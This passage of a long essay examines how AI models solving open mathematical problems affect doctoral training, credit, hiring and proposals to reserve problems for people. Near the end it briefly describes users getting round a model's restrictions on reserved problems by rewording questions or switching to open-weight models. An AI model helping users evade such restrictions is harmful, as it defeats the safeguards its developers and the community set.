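| 20 May | Erdős's unit distance problem | Counterexample | Checked and simplified the proof, then improved the result |
| 6 October | About 4,000 open problems | Full or partial results on 372 | Usually wrote one prompt |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Proof | One mathematician guided the approach |

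### Problems of the size a student would get

None of these counts covers the problems that supervisors choose for students. Famous conjectures and Erdős's puzzles are listed, but a student's first problem typically extends somebody's last paper, and only a few people know it exists. The evidence about such problems is testimony, such as Etingof and Gerovitch's remark about decent results within an hour. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University agrees. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) writes that mathematicians usually find the hard problems too hard, so they make up easier versions, solve them and then vary the details. A year earlier, he writes, the results would have made "perfectly respectable publications", and AI can now generate them easily.

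Neither essay measures how often a model succeeds on a problem of this kind. Etingof and Gerovitch warn that models are better at some kinds of problem than others, and that successes alone do not show how many attempts failed. But in three-hour runs, a model solved a few per cent of 4,000 well-known problems that had defeated experts. The same model would probably do at least as well on questions that a supervisor expects a beginner to answer.

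In his Caltech lecture, Tao pointed out that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved, even after enormous spending on computing. That is reassuring for experienced mathematicians, but beginners usually can't work at the frontier. The problems that AI leaves unsolved tend to be ones that would have made poor first projects anyway. AI's abilities are uneven, so some problems it can't solve may suit a patient student, but nobody knows how to find them in advance.

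Many modest problems remain unsolved only because nobody has given them to an AI model, but far fewer remain that someone using a model couldn't solve in an afternoon. A student can still learn from a problem of the first kind, provided that nobody who hears of it, including the student and the supervisor, gives it to a model.

### Thurston and foliations

William Thurston, who later won the Fields Medal, caused something similar in the early 1970s. He began his career studying foliations, which divide a space into layers that fit together like the pages of a closed book, and quickly proved a series of major theorems, including one that establishes which spaces can have a foliation. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, Thurston recalls that people began to leave the subject within a couple of years. Mathematicians told him they were giving or receiving advice to stay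 out of foliations because he was cleaning the field out. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and Thurston soon moved on as well.

He thought the field still had many interesting questions and that people could probably have answered them. He blamed the way he had written his papers, which assumed a background that newcomers lacked and so made the subject hard to enter. He also thought he had misjudged what other mathematicians wanted. He had supplied answers, but they wanted to understand the subject for themselves, and they needed theorems of their own to get credit.

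When he turned to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he instead put most of his effort into explaining how he thought, in talks and in lecture notes that he sent to more than a thousand people. He was slow to publish all the proofs he knew, which left room for others to earn credit. He believed he received less credit as a result, but the subject flourished and many people came to understand it.

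Thurston's story strongly supports one part of the worry, that students can lose a field long before its problems run out. They choose problems on advice, and advisers steer them away from a field where somebody else is solving the problems. The story also suggests that good explanation and some restraint can keep a field open to students. But the evidence is one man's recollection from about twenty years later, with no figures for how many students left or what became of them.

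Those students could go into other parts of topology, so foliation theory probably lost more than they did. AI is solving problems in many fields at once, and a student who leaves group theory because of it may find the same thing happening in number theory. Thurston could also choose to slow down, but no single person or company can make that choice for everyone with access to a model. In other ways students are better off now, because they can get a model to work on their own problem or explain a step at any hour, which they couldn't get Thurston to do.

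Some mathematicians have already left the Erdős problems in a similar way. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen of them, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because "there is no point anymore". But people with much less training have started working on them, which did not happen with foliations. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, says that people now contact him to suggest working together.

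### Solved problems as exercises

A solved problem can still be a good exercise. A supervisor could give a student a question that AI has answered, withhold the answer, and let the student work on the question for six months. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the MIT mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that nobody can understand anything deep by passively absorbing it, and that this is why classes set problems and doctoral students write dissertations. On that view, the exercise might work because students learn from their own effort, whether or not somebody else has already solved the problem.

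However, the student would miss the uncertainty of an open problem and the practice of deciding whether to give up or look for a counterexample. Supervisors could restore some of that uncertainty by not revealing whether a statement was proved or disproved. According to Leech and colleagues, 78 of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, so the release contains dozens of plausible statements that turned out to be false. Most of them are much too hard for a beginner, but the small Erdős problems that AI has solved would serve the same purpose.

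A student can sometimes do original work without knowing that the problem is open, and believing that a solution exists may even help people find one. In 1939 George Dantzig, a graduate student at Berkeley, arrived late to a statistics class, copied two well-known unsolved problems from the blackboard and solved them, thinking they were homework. Barreto and Price found something similar with GPT-5.2, which made little progress when they described a problem as unsolved, so they presented it as easier than it was.

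Motivation is the more serious difficulty. In a September essay, *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) writes that it is hard to find the will to struggle with a question "when ChatGPT can deliver an answer in seconds". Undergraduates accept exercises with known answers because courses are short and come with grades, but a doctoral student who spent months on such a problem would have no new theorem to show for it.

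### Explaining and repairing proofs

AI's results also create work. Programmers use the term technical debt for the work that quick, untidy code creates later, and Cohn applies it to mathematics. He finds current models much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. Their proofs are often "cryptic, messy, ad hoc, poorly motivated", though they may contain new and important ideas, and going through one carefully can be exceptionally unpleasant. Somebody has to do this before other people can make much use of the result. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results could do all sorts of new things with them.

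A problem solved by AI can still lead people to new results, as the unit distance problem did. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI's model found a counterexample to his conjecture using tools from algebraic number theory. Within weeks, people had substantially improved the result. Later, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of sets of numbers. They could do this because they had understood the earlier solution, which is how apprenticeship problems have traditionally led to the next ones.

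Etingof and Gerovitch propose a different kind of remedy, a "big cleanup" in which mathematicians use AI to correct and formalise the existing literature.

Much of this would be good training, because a student who rebuilds a messy proof has to find out what each step needs, which assumptions are unnecessary, and what the main idea is. Stadlmann did the same when she reread the published estimates behind her bound. Van Doorn describes his routine as digesting an idea from a language model, then simplifying and generalising it, and says his final proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's. But a student who starts from a finished proof does not practise choosing a problem, trying approaches that fail, or judging when to stop.

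Beginners are also poorly equipped to do some of this work. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", as he told Proofs and Prompts. He could make the connection because he had spent years using the trick. Henry Wilton, another contributor, expects that checking and digesting the results he cares about will take months. A doctoral student given one of those papers might need most of a year just to learn the background, though that could still be a year well spent if an expert were available to help.

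This work may not last. OpenAI has promised to improve the exposition and citations in future releases, and a model trained to write clearly would leave less to tidy up. In formalisation, systems such as AxiomProver already write the Lean proofs, so a student hired for such a project would learn mainly by planning. Cohn says that solving a problem and explaining it are different skills, so models may get better at the first without getting better at the second. But a department that redesigned its doctorate around tidying up after AI would be relying on models to keep writing badly for at least another five years.

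### A need for more mathematicians

Two other guest posts on Tao's blog argue that AI will increase the demand for people. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026), a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, imagines many research groups that each spend a term or a year trying to understand a set of ideas from an AI system. If an AI designed a fusion power plant that worked on principles no person had thought of, he would want communities of people to understand why the design works and what justifies confidence in its safety before anyone built it. He answers the objection that AI would make mathematicians so effective that a few could do the job by arguing that deep understanding takes time and that people have biological limits.

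In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) starts from the claim that people need to keep control of AI themselves, because no vastly more capable species has ever let a less capable one control its future. He argues that if a profession commits itself to helping humanity flourish, the advance of AI will create more necessary jobs than there are people to fill them, and that this shortage will eventually force AI to slow down.

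Both arguments are more about what society should want than what it will pay for. A job can be necessary in Loh's sense without anyone funding it, and Sahai asks for sustained funding that does not yet exist. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results from AI, which is a start, but a workshop provides much less time for training than a doctorate.

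Sahai's groups would teach beginners something valuable. He regards struggle as essential to understanding and says people can struggle together, as he has with his own students. The nearest precedent is Andrew Gibson's student seminar in Memphis, which gave its members an overview of a subject but no practice in research. A group that spent a year on an AI proof would go deeper, and if its members then extended the proof or found a simpler one, they would be doing research. But the people Sahai wants to employ would need to judge unfamiliar arguments, and he does not explain how they would learn to do so if they had never constructed difficult arguments themselves.

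### Harder problems with AI's help

Avigad advises beginners to solve harder problems. In his October essay, he argues that AI has solved open problems mostly by combining available techniques, and that some questions will need new kinds of ideas. He published the essay on 5 October, the day before OpenAI's release, and the releases since then make it risky to plan a career around the limits of current models. His other suggestion, to think bigger thoughts, depends less on those limits. His example is Bernhard Riemann, who offered Gauss three possible lecture topics in 1853, when he was about to qualify as a lecturer. Gauss reportedly picked the one Riemann was least prepared for, and the resulting lecture changed geometry. But Riemann was exceptionally talented and had already written a doctoral thesis, so his example may not apply to most beginners.

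Slijepcevic also wants young mathematicians to be bolder. He thinks the culture of mathematics has rewarded incremental questions, and suggests that a statement an ordinary model can prove from one prompt should perhaps count only as a lemma. His main example is the Navier–Stokes equations. In a letter published on 20 November, he wrote that whether fluids can blow up without an outside force remained wide open. The same day, as Tao reported on his blog, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that they can. Slijepcevic's larger goal, a description of how fluids behave as a whole, still stands. But he admits that mathematicians lack even the language and the conjectures to state it properly, so it is hard to see how a student would start on it.

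AI can bring harder problems within a beginner's reach. In May 2026 Barreto and Price, both in their early twenties, co-wrote a paper with Tao and several other established mathematicians. It solved Erdős Problem 1196, one of the more significant results on the list. Yet Price says that he does not know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from the models, and relies on Barreto to help him find people who can. Van Doorn works on the same list with similar tools, but he studies the proofs until he understands them. He had already spent years doing mathematics without AI, and he took six months off work in 2024 to finish his own projects while he was still better at it than AI.

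## How can young mathematicians earn recognition when AI can prove theorems?

A hiring committee could not tell from a list of solved Erdős problems that Wouter van Doorn understands his solutions while Liam Price cannot check his own. Until recently, committees seldom had to look for this difference, because hardly anyone could prove a new theorem without understanding the mathematics around it.

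### The first theorem as evidence

A student's first theorem gives a supervisor evidence that the student can finish a project whose answer nobody knows. Hiring committees and funders rely on it even more, because most of their members work in other fields and cannot easily judge the proof. Instead, they trust the referees who found it new and correct. Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, write that recruiters generally accepted a paper in a respected journal as a sign of expertise, often without looking further.

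David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, describes in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) a profession in which definitions earn no recognition, exposition counts against its author, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He thinks two definitions in his unpublished preprint are better work than anything he proved. He then used one of them to solve a classical problem about reflection groups, and that theorem made his reputation. He writes that the David who solved the problem is "a social parasite of the much better mathematician" who wrote the definitions. His case is less bleak than he makes it sound, because other people have cited the preprint dozens of times and its ideas fill much of a 700-page book.

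Etingof and Gerovitch call the same system an "ownership culture". Mathematicians compete to prove a theorem first, the winner gets a lasting claim to it, and a list of such publications leads to jobs and prizes. They think this culture cannot last if AI does most of the work, and that mathematics may be better off without it. Brune and van Erven (2026) use Tao's terms in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics. They write that careers and doctoral programmes developed under "proof scarcity", when correct proofs of hard results were rare, and that mathematicians are now entering a period of "proof abundance".

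Writing for Proofs and Prompts, Arpan Sadhukhan imagines a school student who obtains a paper worthy of a leading journal and understands almost none of it. Milder cases already exist. One graduate student or postdoc who answered the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues has a couple of papers that are essentially write-ups of proofs AI found. The papers help this person's CV but are not a source of pride. Another respondent avoids AI to learn, has fewer publications than students who use it, and doubts that they disclose their use honestly. A third fears people will assume that everyone uses AI unless they can show otherwise. If that assumption spreads, students who prove theorems unaided will get less credit too.

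### A model of hiring

Pal and Park, both at Harvard, use game theory to study how students and departments might respond. In their model, applicants choose either deep study, which always produces understanding, or shallow study with AI, which takes less effort and produces none. High-potential applicants have many papers either way. Medium-potential applicants have many papers only if they use AI, and low-potential applicants have neither papers nor understanding. A committee sees whether an applicant has many papers and whether they passed a test, such as an interview. Everyone who understands the subject passes, and everyone else fails with probability τ.

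Suppose committees hire applicants who have many papers and pass. If a job is worth W and deep study costs an extra δ, a high-potential applicant who studies deeply gets W − δ. One who relies on AI gets the job only by passing through luck, which is worth (1 − τ)W on average. Deep study is therefore the better choice if

W − δ ≥ (1 − τ)W, which simplifies to τW ≥ δ.

A more accurate interview gives applicants more reason to develop a deep understanding, but only if applicants who fail it are not hired. If a department will hire someone for a long publication list alone, every applicant who can choose how deeply to study will study shallowly, however accurate the interview is.

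Even a department that cares about understanding can fail to get it. If committees expect everyone to rely on AI, they treat each pass as luck and reject the applicant. Students then gain nothing by learning the subject, so the expectation becomes self-fulfilling. One department cannot easily break this pattern alone, because the first people it hires for passing will have passed by luck. Pal and Park conclude that departments should commit together, and in advance, to rewarding understanding.

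They also give an example in which 30% of applicants have high potential, 50% medium and 20% low, and the test catches 90% of those who lack understanding. If only the high-potential applicants study deeply and committees require both many papers and a pass, 86% of the people hired understand their subject. If medium-potential applicants study deeply too, and committees also hire people with few papers who pass, 98% do. Requiring many papers can therefore exclude people who spent their time learning.

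The model is theoretical and provides no evidence about real hiring, and it makes strong assumptions. One is that nobody learns anything while using AI, but some of the programmers and students in the experiments did. Its worst outcome, in which departments hire no one, is also unrealistic for universities that need people to teach calculus.

### Overtaken before the work is finished

New doctoral students used to ask Lance Fortnow how they could compete with famous theorists such as Richard Karp or Avi Wigderson. In *Centaur Math* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, he recalls answering that these theorists had limited time, so a student could work on something they had not got round to, or think about a question for longer. Students now ask the same question about Claude and ChatGPT, and he finds the old answer hard to give.

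The risk of being beaten to a result grows with the length of a project. Suppose, for illustration, that someone else has a 3% chance of solving a student's problem in any given month. The chance that nobody else solves it first is 91% over a three-month project (0.97³) but only 48% over a two-year project (0.97²⁴). Short projects are exposed for less time, but they also tend to be the ones a model can finish in an afternoon. One survey respondent has already avoided at least two projects for fear of spending two months on a known conjecture that AI then solves from a single prompt. Another now considers only problems of their own invention that nobody has written down, and still finds it hard to commit to one.

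Talking about unfinished work has also become riskier. One respondent's research group had agreed to work on a problem with little AI. A visiting graduate student heard the group present its progress, then privately sent its head an AI-generated proof. Other respondents say they share less than they used to, and one would no longer list open problems or future directions in a paper. Omitting these lists protects the writer but deprives other beginners of a place where they often find apprenticeship problems.

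Job applications raise the same difficulty, because applicants usually have to describe their research plans. Thirty-two mathematicians who met in October suggest in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) that departments might accept research statements that leave out future plans. This would make applicants' ideas safer, but newcomers would lose one of their few chances to show good judgement in choosing problems.

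Students used to be able to publish partial results while working on a larger problem. One respondent thinks this is no longer possible, because somebody may quickly solve the whole problem and leave the partial result unpublishable. Students can instead release work early, as Stadlmann apparently did, and accept that the first version will be weaker than if they had waited. But an early claim can do harm if no proof follows. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, and never wrote it up. He now thinks his claim removed anyone else's reason to write up a proof.

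A more direct remedy, proposed in the October summit's report, is for departments to value independent proofs and meaningful partial progress even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. A student who proved a result after an AI did would then lose priority but keep most of the credit. Committees would need evidence that the student had worked independently, such as a supervisor's letter or dated drafts.

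### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The most public quarrel over credit in 2026 involved an established professor. On 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. It shows that a smooth outside force can make the flow "blow up", reaching infinite speeds in a finite time. The two also believed they had a result for a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weakened friction, but it was not ready to publish. The next day, OpenAI announced a blowup proof for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, again with an outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

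Buckmaster published a statement shortly before the announcement. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. He had been using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so the company held some of his prompts. OpenAI denies having seen the work. It also says the prompts he entered over the previous two months could not have influenced its model (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*; KDnuggets, 2026, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*). Axios reports that the company denies any ties to other research (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

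These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have heard that a certain approach was working without seeing any of the proof. Even that would have been valuable, because much of the risk in research is not knowing whether an approach will work. OpenAI's internal records could show when and why it chose the method, but outsiders cannot inspect them. Buckmaster also has a stake in the dispute, because he was competing for the result and his co-author works for one of OpenAI's main rivals.

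*Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, contrasts how the two sides gave credit. Buckmaster credited the research programme's founding ideas to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, not to himself, Alpöge or any language model, and thought Martínez-Zoroa would deserve a Fields Medal. OpenAI's manuscript lists "OpenAI" as its only author. The Belgian researcher objects that readers cannot tell from this who devised the strategy, what the company's staff contributed, or what the agents did. A student would find it just as hard to show that they had contributed an idea to such a paper.

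Buckmaster had a reputation and journalists willing to report his side. A doctoral student in the same position would probably have neither. In his October essay, Buckmaster seeks protection for young mathematicians' ideas, partly from AI companies. He accuses the companies of exploiting unpublished work, private notes and grant applications while competing against their customers with models that the public cannot use. He calls this an "egregious conflict of interest".

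He also declares the race to solve famous open problems over. He can consistently give up on priority and still ask for protection if credit goes to the source of an idea instead of the first complete proof. Axiom's treatment of Stadlmann is an example, but it depended on the company's courtesy and on Stadlmann having already published.

### What students are asking

In October Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor who makes mathematics videos, published a message from an undergraduate who had once hoped for an academic career. The student asks whether academic mathematics will have room for people with "sheer passion" who are not the brightest in the field, or will shrink until only the brightest can enter. The student also asks whether AI will surpass people at pure mathematics research within five to ten years, and describes feeling lost for a couple of months.

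In *What should we tell our students?*, Lozano-Robledo (2026) tells students to "keep calm and carry on studying math." Of all AI's effects, he worries most about losing a generation of mathematicians, because students are choosing careers now, and some who were heading for a doctorate a year ago are considering law school. He admits that nobody knows the answers and that tenure makes it easier for him to be hopeful. He advises students to ask many people and to distrust anyone who is very confident, especially companies preparing to sell shares.

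His advice to hear several opinions is sound, but his case for calm is weaker. It rests partly on the claims that companies hide their failures and that their models are far from able to solve any problem at will. OpenAI's release two days before his post supports the second claim but gives less support to the first, because the company disclosed how often its model had failed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis six weeks later weakened the second claim.

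Students with more experience worry about how committees will judge them. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% of respondents to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues expected AI to make academic posts harder to get. One respondent points out that senior researchers proved their expertise before AI and asks how committees will "know that I'm smart" if a model can replicate the respondent's papers. Another fears a "class struggle" between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't. That fear has some basis, because 62% of the 181 respondents who said how they paid for AI subscriptions paid at least partly themselves.

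A few respondents are more hopeful. One is relieved that new results may count for less and expects this to end the pressure to publish constantly. Another hopes departments will hire better teachers. But one respondent is tired of hearing tenured professors praise understanding, which does nothing for the next generation's anxiety.

### Admissions and jobs

No published figures seem to show that AI has reduced the number of postdoctoral or faculty openings in mathematics for 2026–27. Doctoral places have fallen, but mostly for other reasons. *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生*, by China Science Daily reporter 孙 (2026), cites an Association of American Universities survey in which 55 research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than a year earlier. The figure covers all subjects, and universities made most of those offers before the mathematical results of August and September.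 In mathematics alone, Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse* puts this year's US loss at 200 doctorates and attributes it to cuts to graduate programmes.

In November, Dartmouth College cancelled doctoral admissions in mathematics for 2027–28, about five weeks before the application deadline. The programme normally takes seven to nine students a year, and current students will keep their funding. The official reason is a review of the department, but an unnamed professor there told 孙 that the main causes were weaker federal support for theoretical research and the administration's new priorities, which include AI. The professor also thought that AI had made it harder to justify the traditional doctorate, which the professor estimated costs Dartmouth at least $500,000 per student. George Washington University had paused its mathematics doctorate for a year to save money, and plans to offer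 fully funded places again in autumn 2027.

AI may first affect jobs as an argument in budget meetings. One survey respondent imagines an administrator choosing between a postdoc who costs $40,000 a year and $2,000 of AI use for a professor, and does not trust the administrator to choose well.

### Judging people instead of theorems

Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to hire based on talks, interviews, sustained conversation and recommendation letters from people who know the candidate well. They would add oral examinations to written tests, and would not require a thesis to contain the first proof of anything. They argue that committees should "assess mathematicians, not the provenance of their theorems", so a theorem proved with heavy use of AI would count as much as one proved without it.

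Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, proposes nearly the opposite. He wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give papers written without it more weight in promotion. This would reward students who learned without AI, but committees would have to trust candidates' claims that they hadn't used it. A long conversation about a proof is useful whether or not the candidate found it with AI.

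Pal and Park summarise similar proposals from other groups. A working group in theoretical computer science wants committees to review no more than three works per applicant and to hold chalk talks, in which candidates explain their work at a blackboard. The 24 mathematicians who met in September for Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) recommended giving less weight to the text of a dissertation and more to its oral defence. In the hiring model, oral tests increase τ, while a limit on the number of works reduces the reward for producing many papers.

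Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos for a wide audience, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that academics earn credit for writing "motivated explanations", which show how someone might think of an idea. Unlike a proof, which can begin with a definition, a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after showing what problem it solves, and may start with an approach that fails. For prime gaps, it might begin with the weights of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım, show that their ratio always stays below 4, and only then introduce Maynard's more general functions.

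Senior mathematicians have long been freer to do expository work. Timothy Gowers estimates that editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, which Sanderson considers a model of exposition, took half his working time for about five years. He said that winning a Fields Medal had made him feel freer to take on such projects. A postdoc with a two-year contract could hardly do the same under the present rules. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts that Gowers now proposes giving more credit to people who explain machine results than to those who generate them.

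Explanations are harder to judge than proofs. Sanderson concedes that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations", but suggests asking whether the reader can see where each new idea came from. A more serious problem is that AI may learn to write good explanations too. If it does, written explanations will become weak evidence of their authors' ability, for the same reason that theorems have. Live questioning should remain better evidence, since candidates have to answer without knowing the next question.

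### Cost, bias and scale

Interviewing applicants takes much more time than counting their papers. If a department had 300 applicants for one post and two professors spent an hour with each, the interviews would take 600 hours of staff time. According to the October summit, its recommendations may increase the burden on faculty for a while. In practice a committee would interview only a shortlist, and if it chose the shortlist by counting publications, students would still need a long publication list to get an interview. Reading three works by each applicant would help at this stage, but the committee would have 900 to read.

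Judging people through conversation also introduces biases that a written proof partly avoids. Interviewers may favour people who are confident, speak their language fluently, or remind them of themselves. Letters based on long personal contact are easier to get for students whose departments can pay for travel and invite well-known visitors. Yitang Zhang was a little-known lecturer when he proved the first finite prime gap bound, and he became famous because experts could check his proof without having heard of him. A system based on talks and acquaintance might well have missed him. Theorems are also becoming a less fair test because better-funded applicants can buy more help with them, but interviews are unfair in other ways.

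Students also doubt that jobs will follow the new criteria. One survey respondent finds it hard to imagine anyone paying for explanations of AI proofs on a large scale, and suspects that the idea appeals mainly to people who already have tenure. Another has not yet seen a hiring proposal worth trusting. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue by two mathematicians, is more confident. It predicts that departments will expect new colleagues to communicate well and to have added to human understanding, but notes that future hiring seasons will show whether this is true.

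Until then, a student who spends a year writing a fine explanation is taking a risk, because most of the departments they apply to may still count theorems. One respondent names uncertainty about the criteria as the greatest source of stress. Departments could reduce this uncertainty with little effort by announcing, before applications open, how many papers they will read and how much the interview will count. Pal and Park's model gives them a reason to do so, since a rigorous interview can persuade students to study deeply only if they learn of it while they still have time to.

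## Should some problems be reserved for people, and what else has been proposed?

Better hiring could protect a student's credit after a model has solved their problem, but the student would still lose the chance to solve it first. Tao suggested a more direct protection in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. According to 梦晨, he said it might be necessary to declare certain classes of problem off limits to automated solvers because of their wider value to mathematics, which includes training the next generation. He admitted that such a rule would be hard to enforce while the tools are powerful and widely available, but pointed out that social pressure has had some success in discouraging large-scale spoilers.

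Tao seems to have suggested the idea more than campaigned for it, and he left it out of *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), the essay he based on the lecture. In the closest passage, he writes that mathematicians will need to restrict AI "quite tightly" in education and training, since producing correct homework does not make anyone a mathematician. That advice covers students' own use of AI. Reserving problems for people would restrict everyone else too, so it would address the loss of apprenticeship problems more directly but be much harder to bring about.

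### How a reserve could work

Somebody would have to choose the problems and decide how long to protect them. There are at least three ways to do it.

| Design | Who chooses | How long protection lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public list | A committee or a problem website | Until a person solves the problem | It advertises the problems to anyone with a model |
| Temporary claim | A supervisor registers a student's problem | A fixed period, such as two years | Supervisors may claim more than they need |
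| Private stock | A supervisor or department keeps problems unpublished | As long as the secret lasts | Students elsewhere cannot find them |

A committee for a public list would probably consist of eminent problem solvers, who may not be the best judges of what suits a beginner. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, complains that research mathematics has let success at finishing off major open problems determine who judges all its other aims. Supervisors know better what a second-year student can manage, so they would have to nominate most of the problems.

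A public list also depends on the restraint of everyone who reads it. Suppose 10,000 people are interested in a listed problem and have a strong enough model, and each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the rule. The probability that nobody breaks it is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If only 20 people know about the problem, the probability is 99.8%. A famous problem such as the prime gap bound would be almost impossible to reserve, but a modest question that extends somebody's last paper might stay reserved for years.

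Temporary claims depend on researchers not racing a colleague's student to a result. András Juhász, writing for Proofs and Prompts, doubts that mathematicians were ever so courteous. He says that scooping, or beating someone to a result after hearing of their work, is more common than mathematicians like to admit, and that he always thinks twice before discussing his own projects. A register would make it harder for researchers to say they didn't know about a student's project, but it would also show dishonest ones what to work on.

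First Proof, a project that tests AI, is a small precedent for a private stock of problems. Mathematicians contribute research-level problems that they have solved themselves without ever posting the solution online. A supervisor could set such a problem knowing roughly how hard it is, without having to try a model on it first. But once someone gives the problem to a model, secrecy no longer protects it. Tao reports that in the project's second batch, referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

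The rule would also have to define a breach. A ban on all computing would have excluded Stadlmann's own method, which needed large matrix calculations. A ban on asking a model for a complete proof is closer to what Tao described, and would still allow literature searches and help with code. But this boundary is unclear, because a literature search can return the last lemma a proof needs.

Nobody can detect a private conversation with a model, so a community could enforce the rule only when someone published a result. Companies could do more. They would lose almost nothing by leaving reserved problems out of their tests, and they could train their public models to offer hints on those problems instead of proofs. Users could get round this by rewording the question, much as Barreto and Price got further with an open problem by making it sound easier than it was. Users could also turn to an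 open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the company's restrictions.

### When somebody publishes a solution

Sooner or later a user would publish a solution to a reserved problem. Journals and preprint servers could refuse it, but the author could still post it on a personal or departmental website, as happened with the manuscript containing the prime gap bound of 182. Tao's comparison with spoilers suggests a gentler response: other mathematicians could label the solution clearly and avoid describing it in front of a student working on the problem, so that the student could continue.

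This would protect the student's training better than their credit. A student who avoids reading a published proof can still learn from the problem, just as someone who avoids spoilers can still enjoy a film that others have seen, but the student can no longer be the first to prove the result. To protect credit as well, departments would have to count the student's later, independent proof as nearly equal to the original, as the October summit at Harvard recommended.

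People who spoil a film also gain very little from it, while someone who solves an open problem may gain a publication. Mathematicians could remove much of the temptation to break the reserve by giving no recognition for doing so. This might deter academics and hobbyists who want the profession's respect, but it would have less effect on a company trying to impress customers and investors. It would also need an exception for anyone who accidentally solved a reserved problem while working on something else.

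Tao's idea is therefore most likely to work on a modest scale, with supervisors claiming small, little-known problems for a limited time and a few departments agreeing to honour the claims. This would not have protected the prime gap problem, but it could protect the more ordinary problems most doctoral students start on.

### Juhász's objection

Juhász opposes reserving problems for people. He wants people to remain able to do mathematics and understand it, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved "merely to protect a familiar way of working", and calls a ban for that purpose a form of Luddism. He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks using AI but refuse because they value the experience of running experiments, and a coachman who, threatened by the first cars, insists that the real purpose of travel is to enjoy the journey.

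He argues that if solving the reserved problems has value for the public, keeping AI away from them harms the public, and if it has none, people will ask why anyone is paid to work on them. He asks anyone who wants to exclude AI from a problem to explain what public benefit justifies the exclusion. He adds that a readable AI proof gives everyone new techniques to study, and that most solved problems lead to deeper questions.

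The dilemma overlooks problems that are valuable to work on but whose answers can wait. Tao gave an example on 3 September, before either side had published its blowup proofs. He wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't matter much for its direct physical applications, because engineers and weather forecasters already know what their simulations can and cannot do, and a proof either way would not radically change them. He valued the problem for the further advances it could lead to. The same is true of a prime gap bound, on a smaller scale. Patients need a cure for cancer now, but nobody is harmed if a student takes two years to lower the bound from 240 to 236.

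Medicine itself offers a better comparison than the one Juhász chose. Hospitals let trainees perform parts of operations that a senior surgeon could do faster, because patients will need surgeons in twenty years. Reserving a problem would likewise benefit the public by training a mathematician. If Cohn is right that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, society will still need mathematicians, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, similarly writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that AI threatens the human infrastructure for understanding mathematical truth, though not the truth itself.

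This reply justifies reserving only a small set of problems. It is not a reason to keep AI away from a problem with urgent applications, or from a famous conjecture that no student would attempt. It also holds only if open problems train people better than solved ones with the solutions withheld, which no one has tested. If solved problems work just as well, supervisors can use those, and Juhász is right that excluding AI would achieve nothing.

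His point about readable proofs is weaker than it looks, because a proof can be easy to read but hard to learn from. In the essay, Tao describes the "natural friction" in papers written by people, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which helps readers see where the difficulty lies. AI can remove this friction. He reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he annotated in frustration when he was young, and recalls that he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

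### The two declarations

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics predates the prime gap episode. It grew out of a 2025 workshop in Leiden, the Netherlands, and was published on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Its 23 recommendations are addressed to mathematicians, their organisations and funders, and policymakers. According to 梦晨's summary, the declaration also warns that technology companies may pull research towards problems that suit AI and away from those that matter for understanding.

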